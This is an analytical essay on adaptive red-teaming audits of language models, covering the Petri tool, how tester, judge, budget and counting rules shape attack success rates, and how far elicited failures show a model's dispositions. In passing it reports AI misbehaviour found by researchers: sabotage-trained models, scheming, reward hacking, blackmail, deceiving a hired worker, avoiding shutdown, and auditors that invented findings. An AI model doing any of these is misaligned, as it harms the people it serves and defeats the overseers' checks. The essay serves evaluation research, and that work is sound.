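# What Adaptive Testing Measures: The Target Model or the Tester

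## How an adaptive audit works and what its score depends on

In adaptive testing of a language model, a tester searches for bad behaviour by basing each probe on how the model answered earlier ones. The tester can be a person, a program or an AI model, and the model or system under test is called the target. A judge, human or automated, reads the target's responses and decides which count as failures. Developers and outside researchers use these tests to learn whether a model will deceive its users, help with crimes or cheat on its assigned work, and they often report the result as a number. The most common is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of goals for which the judge records a failure. A goal is one specific behaviour that the tester tries to bring out, such as compliance with one harmful request. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026)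 reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the usual name for this kind of adversarial testing, and found that 66 used an ASR.

An ASR depends on the tester as well as the target. Suppose attacks succeed on 30% of goals against one model and 10% against another. If the first model's tester had fifty attempts at each goal and the second's had five, or if the first tester was more skilled, the gap may come entirely from the testing. Published results contain similar mismatches. *ACEA* (2026) describes an arena in which attacking and defending programs develop against each other, and it reports success rates against four targets. As the paper acknowledges, the results for one target came from a different state of the attacker, so a difference between that target and the other three may reflect the attacker as well as the target. The paper's largest contrast doesn't have this problem, because it compares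 two targets tested with the same attacker state. The same pairing of attack and defence never succeeded against one and succeeded in 70% of rounds against the other.

### Fixed lists and adaptive tests

With a fixed list, every model gets the same questions whatever it answers. If the judge makes no errors, a difference between two models' failure rates then reflects the models or chance. But the list covers only failures that somebody thought of beforehand. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using static evaluations to measure known risks and adversarial auditing to stress-test the model, along with monitoring during training and deployment. An adaptive tester can follow up an evasive answer, drop an approach that isn't working and pursue one that is. This lets it find failures that no list contains, but it also means that two targets never get exactly the same test.

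Some researchers turn adaptive audits into a fixed test. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used an AI tester to run 20 ten-turn adaptive audits on each of several fine-tuned models. The researchers kept the 50 most concerning prompts per model, pooled them, and had every model answer the whole pool once. All the models therefore faced the same questions, but those questions still depended on the search that produced them. The prompts came from audits of four kinds of fine-tuned model and none came from the model without fine-tuning, so a prompt that would have drawn a concerning response only from that model could not enter the pool.

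### One audit by Petri

Anthropic released Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), an open-source tool for adaptive audits, in October 2025. It uses three models: a target, a judge and a tester, which Petri's documentation calls the auditor.

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short text in ordinary language that describes what the tester should investigate. One seed in Anthropic's *Core Concepts*, a guide to an earlier version of the tool, describes a financial firm with client files and a planned change to an AI adviser's instructions. In another, the tester must communicate only in up and down arrows. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows a single seed through the whole procedure. In that seed, the tester plays a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't know it, to see whether the target will support irrational or destructive plans.

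The tester first writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), which may be just "You are a helpful assistant", and declares any tools that the scenario needs. The tools are simulated, so no code runs and the tester makes up their results. The tester then sends an opening message. In the worked example, the user has been awake for two days and wants help with a plan to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada. The target receives the system prompt, the message and the list of tools, but not the seed or the tester's plan.

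The tester then reads each of the target's replies and sends the next message or tool result, until it ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit.

The tester can also rewind, which Petri calls rollback. If the target answers the Nevada message by urging the user to talk to someone they trust, the tester can return to an earlier point in the conversation and send a softer message that leaves out the savings and asks for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Rewinding removes the abandoned branch from the target's conversation but not from the tester's, so the tester can base its second attempt on what went wrong with the first. The seed in this example calls for rewinding "liberally" whenever the target declines or is lukewarm.

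When the conversation ends, the judge reads the full transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, citing numbered messages as evidence. In Meridian Labs' illustrative verdict for the manic-episode seed, the target scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy, 4 for concerning behaviour and 1 for awareness of being in a test. The judge gives the 6 because the target offered encouragement and logistical help "once the auditor softened the framing". If the tester had stopped at the first refusal, the same target would presumably have scored lower. The judge also grades the audit itself, flagging conversations that went in loops or in which the tester never built a valid scenario, and the documentation advises checking those grades before trusting the rest.

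Rewinding complicates scoring enough that some researchers turn it off. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) disabled it "to simplify measurement", leaving one branch per audit. The paper also dropped 32 of Petri's 181 seeds, some because they did not work without rewinding, so restricting what the tester could do also changed the set of goals.

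### From Petri's first release to Petri 3.0

The first release included a trial of 111 seeds on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January 2026, added 70 new seeds and a filter that makes the tester rewrite implausible moves, and reported results from two testers and three judges. Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. On 8 May, Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reported the new version and the project's transfer to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. Anthropic said the transfer was meant to keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that others would accept its results as neutral. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current documentation, describes the tool as a collaboration with the red team of the UK AI Security Institute. It lists more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions. By default, the limit is 30 turns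 and rewinding is on.

The main change in version 3.0 is that the tester and the target are now separate components, so a researcher can alter one at a time. This matters for measurement because the tester in a standard Petri audit writes the target's system prompt and invents its tools, so part of what looks like the target's configuration is the tester's work. An add-on named Dish uses the separation to put a real agent program in the target's place. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this program runs in a sandbox with its own system prompt and tools, instead of ones the tester supplies. A researcher can then change the tester without changing the target's working conditions. Petri 3.0 also includes Bloom, a companion tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, whereas Petri covers many behaviours.

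The older code is still available on a separate repository branch, and Meridian Labs has continued to revise the new code, changing how branches work and how custom targets connect. A description of a Petri test is therefore incomplete without the version used.

### Six things that move the score

What an adaptive test reports is the output of a function with several inputs:

score = f(target and its configuration, tester, goals, budget, judge, counting rule)

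Only the first of these belongs to the target, and even there the researcher often chooses the configuration. Each can change the score without any change to the model's weights.

Configuration covers the system prompt, the tools and the sampling settings. In its first Petri study, Anthropic had models act as autonomous agents in fictional organisations, planted evidence of wrongdoing in the organisations' files, and scored the models' attempts to report it on their own initiative. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored about 0.25 in the original scenario and under 0.05 in a version that removed the agency its system prompt had granted. All seven models in the comparison scored at or near their lowest in that version.

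The tester affects the score through its ability, its instructions and the material available to it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) varied only the material. They measured reward hacking, defined as using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks, across four pairings of tester and target. When the tester could read transcripts of the target's work on a related benchmark, average scores rose in all four pairings, in one from 1.7 to 6.1 on the ten-point scale. When it could draw on an outside codebase instead, scores fell in the two pairings where they had room to fall, in one from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving the tester only the benchmark's abstract reproduced most of the rise, which suggests that a paragraph describing the behaviour raised scores more than the transcripts themselves did. The evidence is limited because each combination had about 20 audits,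 the rise did not appear under a different framing of reward hacking, and two other behaviours showed no consistent effect.

Instructions differ between tools too. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes Gram, whose tester is told to observe the target and not to attack it. The score also depends on the tester's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that the gap between tester and target on capability benchmarks predicts how often attacks on a given target succeed. Training can raise that ability. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit as well as the larger Opus 4.6. Two of their earlier reward schemes taught the tester to manufacture alarming findings, so a tester that reports more failures is not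 always better.

The average score depends on which goals are chosen. If a target scores 0.5 whenever a seed gives it an opportunity to deceive and 0 otherwise, it will average 0.1 on a library where 20 of 100 seeds give it that opportunity, and 0.3 where 60 do. Anthropic says Petri's averages also depend on the mix of seeds, which it calls "largely arbitrary", and advises reading them as comparisons between models. Some goals may also not test what they are meant to. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) checked ten requests that an earlier study had counted as breaches of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged one to be a clear breach, seven borderline and two plainly allowed.

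The attack budget is the number of attempts and turns, and the amount of computation and time, that the tester may use. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) kept the attack method fixed and raised the number of attempts allowed per goal. Going from 10 to 20 attempts added little against Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Against OpenAI's gpt-oss models, most of the gains came between 10 and 50 attempts, so a researcher who stopped at 10 would have missed most of what the method could do to them.

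Conversation length can also determine whether a difference between models shows up. In Petri audits of up to 30 turns, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) found less concerning behaviour in models whose training data had gone through a particular filter. At 10 turns the benefit was gone. The filtered models scored 0.31 above the base model's average, and the unfiltered ones scored 0.26 above it. The paper treats the 10-turn result as a missing effect rather than a reversed one, because its shorter runs covered the training strategies unevenly.

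The score also depends on which judge labels the responses. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on identical responses. For 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another, while labels by the paper's first author gave 5.0%. The judge with the higher figure had counted dozens of refusals as successes, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. The two judges also disagreed about whether Llama-3 or the older Llama-2 was the weaker model, though only one of those differences remained significant after statistical correction. The cutoff for success can also change the score. When one judge graded responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 but 1.3% when only a 5 counted.

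Using the same judge throughout does not solve this problem, because it may make different kinds of mistakes on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case where two systems both fail exactly half the time and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the responses from each. The judge makes more false alarms than misses on one system and more misses than false alarms on the other, so their expected scores are 60% and 46%, respectively.

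The last factor is the counting rule, which turns many responses into one score. A request that succeeds on 1% of single tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. An earlier study tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 plainly worded requests, with one response to each, and reported a failure rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same requests, at a setting that makes output more random, and counted a request as a failure if any response to it failed. The failure rate was 83% without any attack. They also used a different judge, so the counting rule may not account for the whole rise.

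Averages can also understate a problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran Petri on five models, including three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The average scores clearly exposed only one of the three, but a human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts from the same runs caught all three.

### Why each target gets a different conversation

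Those six inputs would be easier to hold steady if a test consisted of one question and one answer. The tester would write its question before the target had said anything, and every target could receive the same one. In a conversation this holds for the opening message only. Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the tester's messages and y₁, y₂ and so on for the target's replies. The probability of a given transcript is then a product over turns:

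P(transcript) = ∏ₜ P(xₜ | all earlier messages; tester) × P(yₜ | all earlier messages and xₜ; target)

A reported average is taken over transcripts drawn from this distribution. Replacing the target immediately changes the second factor. From the second turn on, it also changes the messages the tester sends, even if the tester is the same model with the same instructions.

For example, two targets given the manic-episode seed can end up being tested on different requests. One target goes along with emptying the savings account, and the tester builds on that. Another refuses, so the tester rewinds and asks about a road trip, which the target helps with. Both transcripts now contain a failure, but the second target failed at a milder request, which it met because it had refused the first one. The judge still has to score both transcripts on the same scale.

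Slater and colleagues describe such transcripts as "collaboratively constructed" by tester and target, so their statistical model treats each tester-target pairing as a separate condition. Their sycophancy results suggest this is prudent. With GPT-5.6 Sol as tester, access to the outside codebase cut the odds of a higher score to about a quarter when the target was DeepSeek V4 Flash, but multiplied them by about three and a half when it was Grok 4.5. The samples are small, and the paper reports the contrast only as description. If the contrast holds up, no single correction for the codebase's effect would work for both targets.

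Going back to single questions would avoid these problems but would miss some failures. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* starts from records of real coding sessions and lets the tester continue them for several turns, on the grounds that some behaviour does not appear after a single added request.

A more modest remedy is to limit how much the tester improvises. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, covering 16 scenarios with five repeats each under two set-ups. In the ordinary set-up, the tester worked from a short seed and invented new files, a new task and a new user each time, so five repeats of a scenario were "closer to five different audits that share a topic". Many of the cases flagged in this set-up resulted from the tester nudging the target towards sabotage. In the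 other set-up, the tester followed a detailed plan with a prescribed workspace, system prompt and persona. The environments stayed much the same across repeats, and the flagged cases more often reflected the target's own choices. Repeats still diverged, but mainly because the target took a different path through the same environment, which is the kind of variation an audit is meant to observe. The tester also occasionally departed from its plan and nudged the target.

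## Deciding what the audit is meant to measure

Anyone planning an audit has to decide what it should establish before choosing a tester or a budget. Suppose a company wants to release a coding agent, and an AI tester tries in one conversation after another to make the agent delete a customer's backups and hide the deletion. The tester succeeds on the 400th attempt. The company could draw four different conclusions, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

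The most modest claim is that the failure is possible: in at least one situation, this agent will delete backups and hide it. If the judge read the transcript correctly, the transcript proves this. A claim about reachability adds a tester and a limit on attempts, for example that a tester like this one can cause the failure within 400 attempts. One successful search is weak evidence for that, because a second search might find nothing in 400 attempts. A claim about effort gives the number of attempts the failure usually takes, and one search is a poor guide to this too. If every attempt had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of attempts needed would be about as large as the average. A claim about rate might be that the agent does this in one of every 400 conversations with customers. The audit doesn't support that claim, because the tester chose its conversations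 to cause the failure and customers don't.

Write q(s) for the probability that the target fails in situation s, where the situation includes the system prompt, the tools and the conversation so far. Write T for the number of attempts the tester needs for its first success. The four claims then concern different quantities:

- possibility: whether q(s) > 0 for some s
- reachability: P(T ≤ b) for a stated budget b
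- cost: the budget b at which P(T ≤ b) reaches a stated level, such as one half
- rate: the average of q(s) over a stated distribution of situations

Reachability is the probability of finding a failure within a given budget, and cost is the budget needed to reach a given probability, so an auditor can read both from the same curve. Possibility, as defined here, is too easy to satisfy, because a model that samples its output at random gives almost any text a tiny probability. A more useful definition would require a minimum failure rate, such as failure in at least half of all replays of the same conversation.

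A failure that is rare in ordinary use can be easy for a tester to find, and a more common one can be missed. A target might misbehave in only one ordinary conversation in a million, yet a skilled tester might make it misbehave within ten attempts. Another might misbehave in one conversation in 200, always when a spreadsheet is very long, and pass an audit because the tester never tried spreadsheets.

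### Which decisions need which claim

A developer who wants to fix a flaw, or list it among a model's known failures, needs only the possibility claim. So does anyone checking an argument that a model cannot do something. Developers sometimes make such arguments in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines one whose headline claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". A single confirmed case of such harm would refute that claim. The review also notes that the supporting argument is narrower than the headline and covers only harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. A misaligned model that caused severe harm openly would refute the headline but not the argument about scheming. An auditor therefore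 needs the exact wording of the claim before looking for counterexamples.

A company that expects attacks needs an audit that measures reachability with a budget at least as large as its likely attackers'. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), attackers who know about a defence will probably adapt their attacks to get round it, so testing with attacks that do not adapt gives only a baseline.

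The number of attempts needed to break the agent matters when a safeguard is meant to slow attackers down. If it typically takes 400 attempts and the company suspends an account after 20 suspicious ones, most attackers with a single account will fail. If it typically takes five, the suspension comes too late. For most decisions about ordinary use, the company needs to know how often the agent fails, so that it can estimate how many incidents to expect in a month and how many reviewers to hire for the agent's work.

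### The quantity behind the number

In statistics, an estimate is a number computed from data, and the estimand is the precisely defined quantity that the number is meant to approximate. Chouldechova and colleagues show why the difference matters with an imaginary clinical trial in which 40% of patients on standard care are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new treatment. These figures are indisputable as a description of the trial's patients. Concluding that the treatment would improve survival among patients in general means inferring the estimands from the estimates, which requires at least a significance test. Calling the treatment superior requires a further judgement, because side effects, price and access may also matter.

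If the 65% were instead the share of patients alive after two years, enrolling more patients would narrow the margin of error but would not make the comparison valid, because two-year and three-year survival are different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues think no reasonable medical study would contain this mistake, but they find similar ones in published comparisons of attack success rates.

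Their remedy is to write down a "probabilistic threat model" before running any attacks. It has three components. The success criterion defines which responses an ideal expert would consider undesirable. The goal distribution specifies the harmful requests of interest and the weight each gets. The conditions cover the constraints, resources and information under which the attacks take place. Together with a rule for combining the results, these components define the estimand. The experiment itself substitutes a judge for the success criterion and a finite list of requests for the goal distribution.

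Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the true values of the estimands would answer the question. The two survival rates do not meet this requirement. Measurement validity means that the experiment measures the estimands accurately. A judge whose error rates differ between targets can prevent this. A precise definition is not enough. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, someone could define an undesirable response as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

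For the Petri audit about the user near a manic episode, an estimand could be the probability that a named tester, with 30 turns and permission to rewind, gets the target to give practical help with a self-destructive plan. This probability would be averaged over scenarios written to a stated recipe, and a panel of psychiatrists would decide what counts as practical help. Forbidding rewinds or replacing the tester would change the estimand, so anyone comparing targets has to keep the tester and the rewind rule the same.

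Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves only as an "existence proof". A search for unknown problems does not need a goal distribution unless someone converts its results to a percentage and compares that percentage with another.

### Vulnerability and propensity

Reachability and cost both describe a target's vulnerability, which is how readily it fails under a tester of stated strength. Even with a fixed set of attacks, vulnerability has several definitions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the average effect of all the attacks, the effect of the single best attack on every input, and the effect of choosing the best attack for each input separately. In symbols, with I(a, x) for the impact of attack a on input x, the last two are

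V_worst = maxₐ E_x[I(a, x)]

V_adaptive = E_x[maxₐ I(a, x)]

Suppose a tester has two methods and ten goals. Method A reaches six goals, and method B reaches four, including two that A also reaches. The two methods average 50%, and the better one scores 60%. A tester that always picked the right method for each goal would reach eight goals, or 80%. With the same methods available, choosing the best one for each goal can never score lower than using the best single method throughout, and the difference between the two scores shows how much an attacker gains by choosing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against manipulated images, recommends reporting the best attack for each image. A real tester has to find out by trial which method works on which goal, so with a limited budget it will usually score below 80%.

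A rate claim is about propensity, which is how often the target shows a behaviour across a stated range of situations. A propensity figure means little without that range. *PropensityBench* (2025) examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, rather than what they can do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misbehaved in 2.2% and 7.8% of standard tests, but under operational pressure the rates rose to as much as 59.3%. Each set of figures describes the models' behaviour only under the conditions tested, so a company deploying such a model needs the figure for conditions like its own.

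Researchers can also narrow the range unintentionally by how they pick scenarios. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios to test whether agents scheme. They call a setting propensity-oriented if it gives the agent no long-term goal and no hints about how to pursue one, and capability-oriented if it gives either. They first ran every candidate scenario on four models with a goal and a light hint, and kept it only if at least one model schemed. The benchmark's rates therefore apply to scenarios in which some model had already schemed, and are weak evidence of how often agents scheme in ordinary work. Its comparisons between settings are more reliable, because they vary one factor within the same scenarios. Adding a long-term goal sharply increased scheming in all five agents tested.

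*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects to aggregate rates more generally because they depend on the mix of test questions, often come from hypothetical questions with nothing at stake, and can confuse propensity with ability. For instance, a model too weak to find the backups would get a perfect score for not deleting them.

They propose estimating a position θ on a scale, such as one running from reckless to overcautious. Each test item has a band of positions, from l to u, within which a model is likely to do well:

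P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steeply the curve falls at the edges of the band, and A scales the peak to 1. In the paper's example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average, but a reckless model picks the $500 gamble instead and an overcautious one takes the $10. Because the band is a property of the item and θ is a property of the model, a different mix of items should give roughly the same θ if the method works.

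In their experiments, θ estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But the four traits they tested were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They also used easy multiple-choice questions so that ability would not affect the results. It is unclear whether one number could summarise a tendency to sabotage, which might depend on a single rare trigger. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) provides rubrics and test items for further traits. Developers are at an early stage of measuring propensities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a section on them but reports only one assessment, of honesty, and says that realistic tests are difficult to develop.

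### When a failure reveals a disposition

Audit reports often go beyond rates and make claims about a model's dispositions, such as that it tends to deceive or is willing to sabotage. Philosophers have long argued about what such claims mean, mostly using examples like glasses and electric wires.

The simplest account is the simple conditional analysis, on which a glass is disposed to break when struck if, and only if, it would break if someone struck it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among those who endorsed it. When a failure took a long search to find, the verdict depends on how the auditor describes the trigger, and the analysis does not settle which description to use. If the trigger is the exact conversation that the tester arrived at, and the agent deletes the backups whenever the auditor replays it, then the agent is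 disposed to delete them. If the trigger is a customer asking for help to free some disk space, the many attempts in which the agent did not delete the backups count against the claim that it is disposed to.

C. B. Martin argued against the analysis by imagining a device called an electro-fink, which detects when something is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live. Touching the wire then produces a current, even though the wire had no disposition to conduct before the device acted. In reverse, the device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact. A disposition that would vanish when tested is called finkish. The dead wire finkishly lacks the disposition to conduct, because testing for it would make it appear.

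Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) adds the case of a sorcerer who watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. Lewis argues that the glass is still fragile because it is an exact duplicate of the unprotected glasses from the same production line, and duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Lewis replaces the simple analysis with one based on the intrinsic properties a thing already has. The thing has the disposition if one of these properties, if it remained, would combine with the trigger to cause the response, without help from any other intrinsic property the thing gains in the process.

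An audit can work like an electro-fink. Suppose a tester spends twenty turns coaxing a coding agent into playing an embittered employee, and the agent then deletes the backups in that role. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so by Lewis's test the model is disposed to delete backups once someone has talked it into the role. This does not show that the agent, as customers first meet it, is disposed to delete backups when it has access to them, because the agent lacked that role until the tester supplied it.

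In an example from Lewis, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but anyone who troubles him will regret it because he has a very big brother. Lewis assigns the dangerous disposition to the brother. Similarly, if the tester proposes the deletion, works out how to hide it and makes up the tool results, much of what looks dangerous in the transcript may come from the tester.

Something outside an object can also keep its disposition from showing. Packing material stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile, which philosophers call masking the disposition. A filter that blocks an agent's dangerous commands does much the same. Choi and Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, reply that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only when struck without its packing. An auditor can use both descriptions. Choi and Gundersen's suits a claim about the finished product, including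 its filter, but a customer who buys the model without the filter needs to know what the model itself is disposed to do.

Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) lets dispositions come in degrees, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as all or nothing. One of its examples, recounted in Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, is a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block survives almost any blow, but if it falls on one corner at exactly the right angle and force, a chain reaction destroys it. Nobody would call the block fragile. On Manley and Wasserman's account, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the specific cases that count as triggers. One thing is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger share of those cases.

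On this account, a failure found only after 400 attempts may be an Achilles' heel. It shows that the share of triggering cases is above zero. The length of the search suggests that the share is small, but only if the tester was competent and looked widely. The proportion that counts as suitable depends on context, and the threshold for calling an agent unsafe may be far lower than the one for calling a block fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the possible cases are infinite, so talk of proportions needs some way of weighting them. An auditor faces the same problem when choosing a distribution of situations.

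Chance complicates this further. Vetter imagines an object that has a 99% chance of breaking however anyone drops it. It is never strictly true that the object would break if dropped, yet it is surely fragile. Vetter's solution is to make each case specific enough to include the outcome, and then count outcomes. Hájek's *Minkish dispositions* similarly argues that a thing can have a disposition without displaying it on a given occasion. If a model samples its replies at random, one harmless replay therefore does not show that it lacks a harmful disposition.

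Counting outcomes hides a difference that matters to an auditor. One target might fail 1% of the time in every situation, while another always fails in 1% of situations and never in the rest. Both have an overall failure rate of 1%. If a tester picks a situation at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% for the first target and 1% for the second. Replaying a failure distinguishes them, because only the second target will fail again every time.

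### The dispute over elicited failures

The usual view in computer security is that one reachable failure matters however the tester found it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* holds that a strong defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones, within the limits that its threat model sets for the attacker. One successful attack within those limits therefore refutes the claim that a defence is strong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, tells evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best attack. On this view, the 399 failed attempts provide no reassurance, since an attacker can discard them and reuse the 400th.

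*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticizes how researchers have used such findings as evidence of scheming. It compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which became famous as evidence that she could combine words. But researchers had not calculated how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they expected.

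Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. However, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model could not. In another study, a model blackmailed an employee over an affair, but the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting its goal and put it under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such results show that a model can behave harmfully but reveal relatively little about its propensity to do so, because nobody knows whether it would have done the same in a less contrived situation.

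Summerfield and colleagues also ask for better controls. Some models kept working when they had instructions both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, and researchers described this as avoiding shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model an equivalent conflict about something harmless, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavered just as often over desserts, the conflicting instructions would be enough to explain the result.

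Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are making different claims. The 400th conversation proves that the failure is possible and gives some evidence that it is reachable, which is what a security team wants to know. It does not establish that the model tends to fail this way, which is what Summerfield and colleagues are asking about. One study they discuss, in which a model traded on inside information and lied about it, presented its single example as an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents in online posts, excludes behaviour that a person brought out through jailbreaking or red teaming, treating it as human misuse. That rule makes sense for counting spontaneous incidents, but a security team that adopted it would have to discard its main findings.

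Summerfield and colleagues say that perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis, because randomness alone will produce some lapses. They are right when the audit is meant to measure whether a model tends to misbehave. But if a developer has promised that an agent will never delete backups without permission, perfect behaviour is the claim under test, and even an accidental deletion refutes it.

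They also reject the argument that anecdotes are good enough for studying worst cases. If a tennis player calls a ball out when it was in, they say, one call cannot show whether the player is cheating or made a mistake. But an auditor can restore the exact conversation and sample the next reply a hundred times. If the agent deletes the backups in 90 of them, the original failure was not a fluke. The result still applies only to that conversation, so it can confirm an Achilles' heel without showing that the block is fragile.

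The security argument depends on someone searching for the trigger, which is a reasonable assumption for an agent that guards passwords. If the worry is that an agent will sabotage its operator's work unprompted, there may be no attacker, and the operator needs to know how often the trigger will come up on its own.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model which can scheme but has no propensity to do so still poses a risk. They consider this risk "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is reassuring if the people giving the instructions mean well. If an attacker can also give instructions, the model's compliance makes the attack work, and a low propensity to scheme in ordinary use offers little protection.

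## Choosing how the tester may adapt

Examination boards have used adaptive tests for decades. The GRE and the GMAT, two admissions tests for graduate study, adjust their questions to how a candidate is doing. Universities compare candidates' scores even though two candidates may have few questions in common. Statistical theory gives the conditions under which such a comparison works, and an open-ended audit of a language model doesn't meet several of them. An auditor who wants to compare targets can restrict how the tester adapts, or let it search freely and accept a different kind of comparison.

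### Comparing people who answered different questions

Computerized adaptive testing relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that place people and questions on one scale. Each person has an ability θ. Each question, or item, has a difficulty b on the same scale and a discrimination a, which sets how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

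P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, P is one half. With a = 1, someone one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and someone one unit below it 27% of the time.

An item reveals most about a person when the examiner can't predict the answer. The model expresses this as the item's information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a = 1, a perfectly matched item provides 0.25 units of information. An item two units too easy or too hard provides only 0.105, so the examiner would need more than two of them to learn as much as from one matched item. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Forty perfectly matched items with a = 1 give a standard error of about 0.32.

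Before the test, the examiner gives the items to a large group of people and estimates a and b for each item, which psychometricians call calibration. The test itself is a loop:

1. Select the unused item with the most information at the current estimate of θ.
2. Score the answer as right or wrong.
3. Update the estimate to the θ that best fits all the answers so far.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise select another item.

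Suppose Ana has an ability of −1 and Ben an ability of 1, and every item has a = 1. The loop soon gives Ana items with a difficulty near −1 and Ben items with a difficulty near 1, so each gets about 20 of 40 such items right. When all the items have the same discrimination, the best-fitting θ is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. That is −1 for Ana's items and 1 for Ben's. Since both got the same number right, the whole difference between their scores comes from the difficulties of the items. If both had answered 40 items of difficulty 0 instead, Ana would have got about 11 right and Ben about 29.

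A raw ASR from an adaptive tester can hide the same kind of difference. A tester might open with a blunt request and apply more elaborate pressure each time the target refuses. Two targets could each fail on half of the goals, giving both an ASR of 50%, even if the first fails only at the blunt request and the second only after a long role play. An examiner would distinguish them by the difficulty of the probes that worked, but auditors rarely have measured difficulties.

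### What the comparison requires

Calibration has to come first and put all the items on a common scale. Otherwise, we can't tell whether Ana and Ben, who each got 20 items right, did equally well.

The way the test selects items also matters. Choosing Ben's questions according to Ben's own answers looks like a source of bias, but Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?*, show that the probability of a test record splits into two factors:

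P(items and answers | θ) = ∏ₜ P(item t | earlier answers) × ∏ₜ P(answer t | item t, θ)

The first factor describes the selection and does not contain θ, so it has no effect on which θ fits best. The scorer can ignore how the items were chosen as long as the choice depended only on answers in the record. If an examiner had instead seen Ben's practice papers and picked questions he had got wrong there, Ben would do worse than the difficulties predict, and his score would be too low. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, treat unanswered questions as missing data and ask when a scorer may ignore why they are missing, including in tests where people choose their own tasks. Someone who picks the questions they expect to get right will look more able than they are if the scorer ignores the choice.

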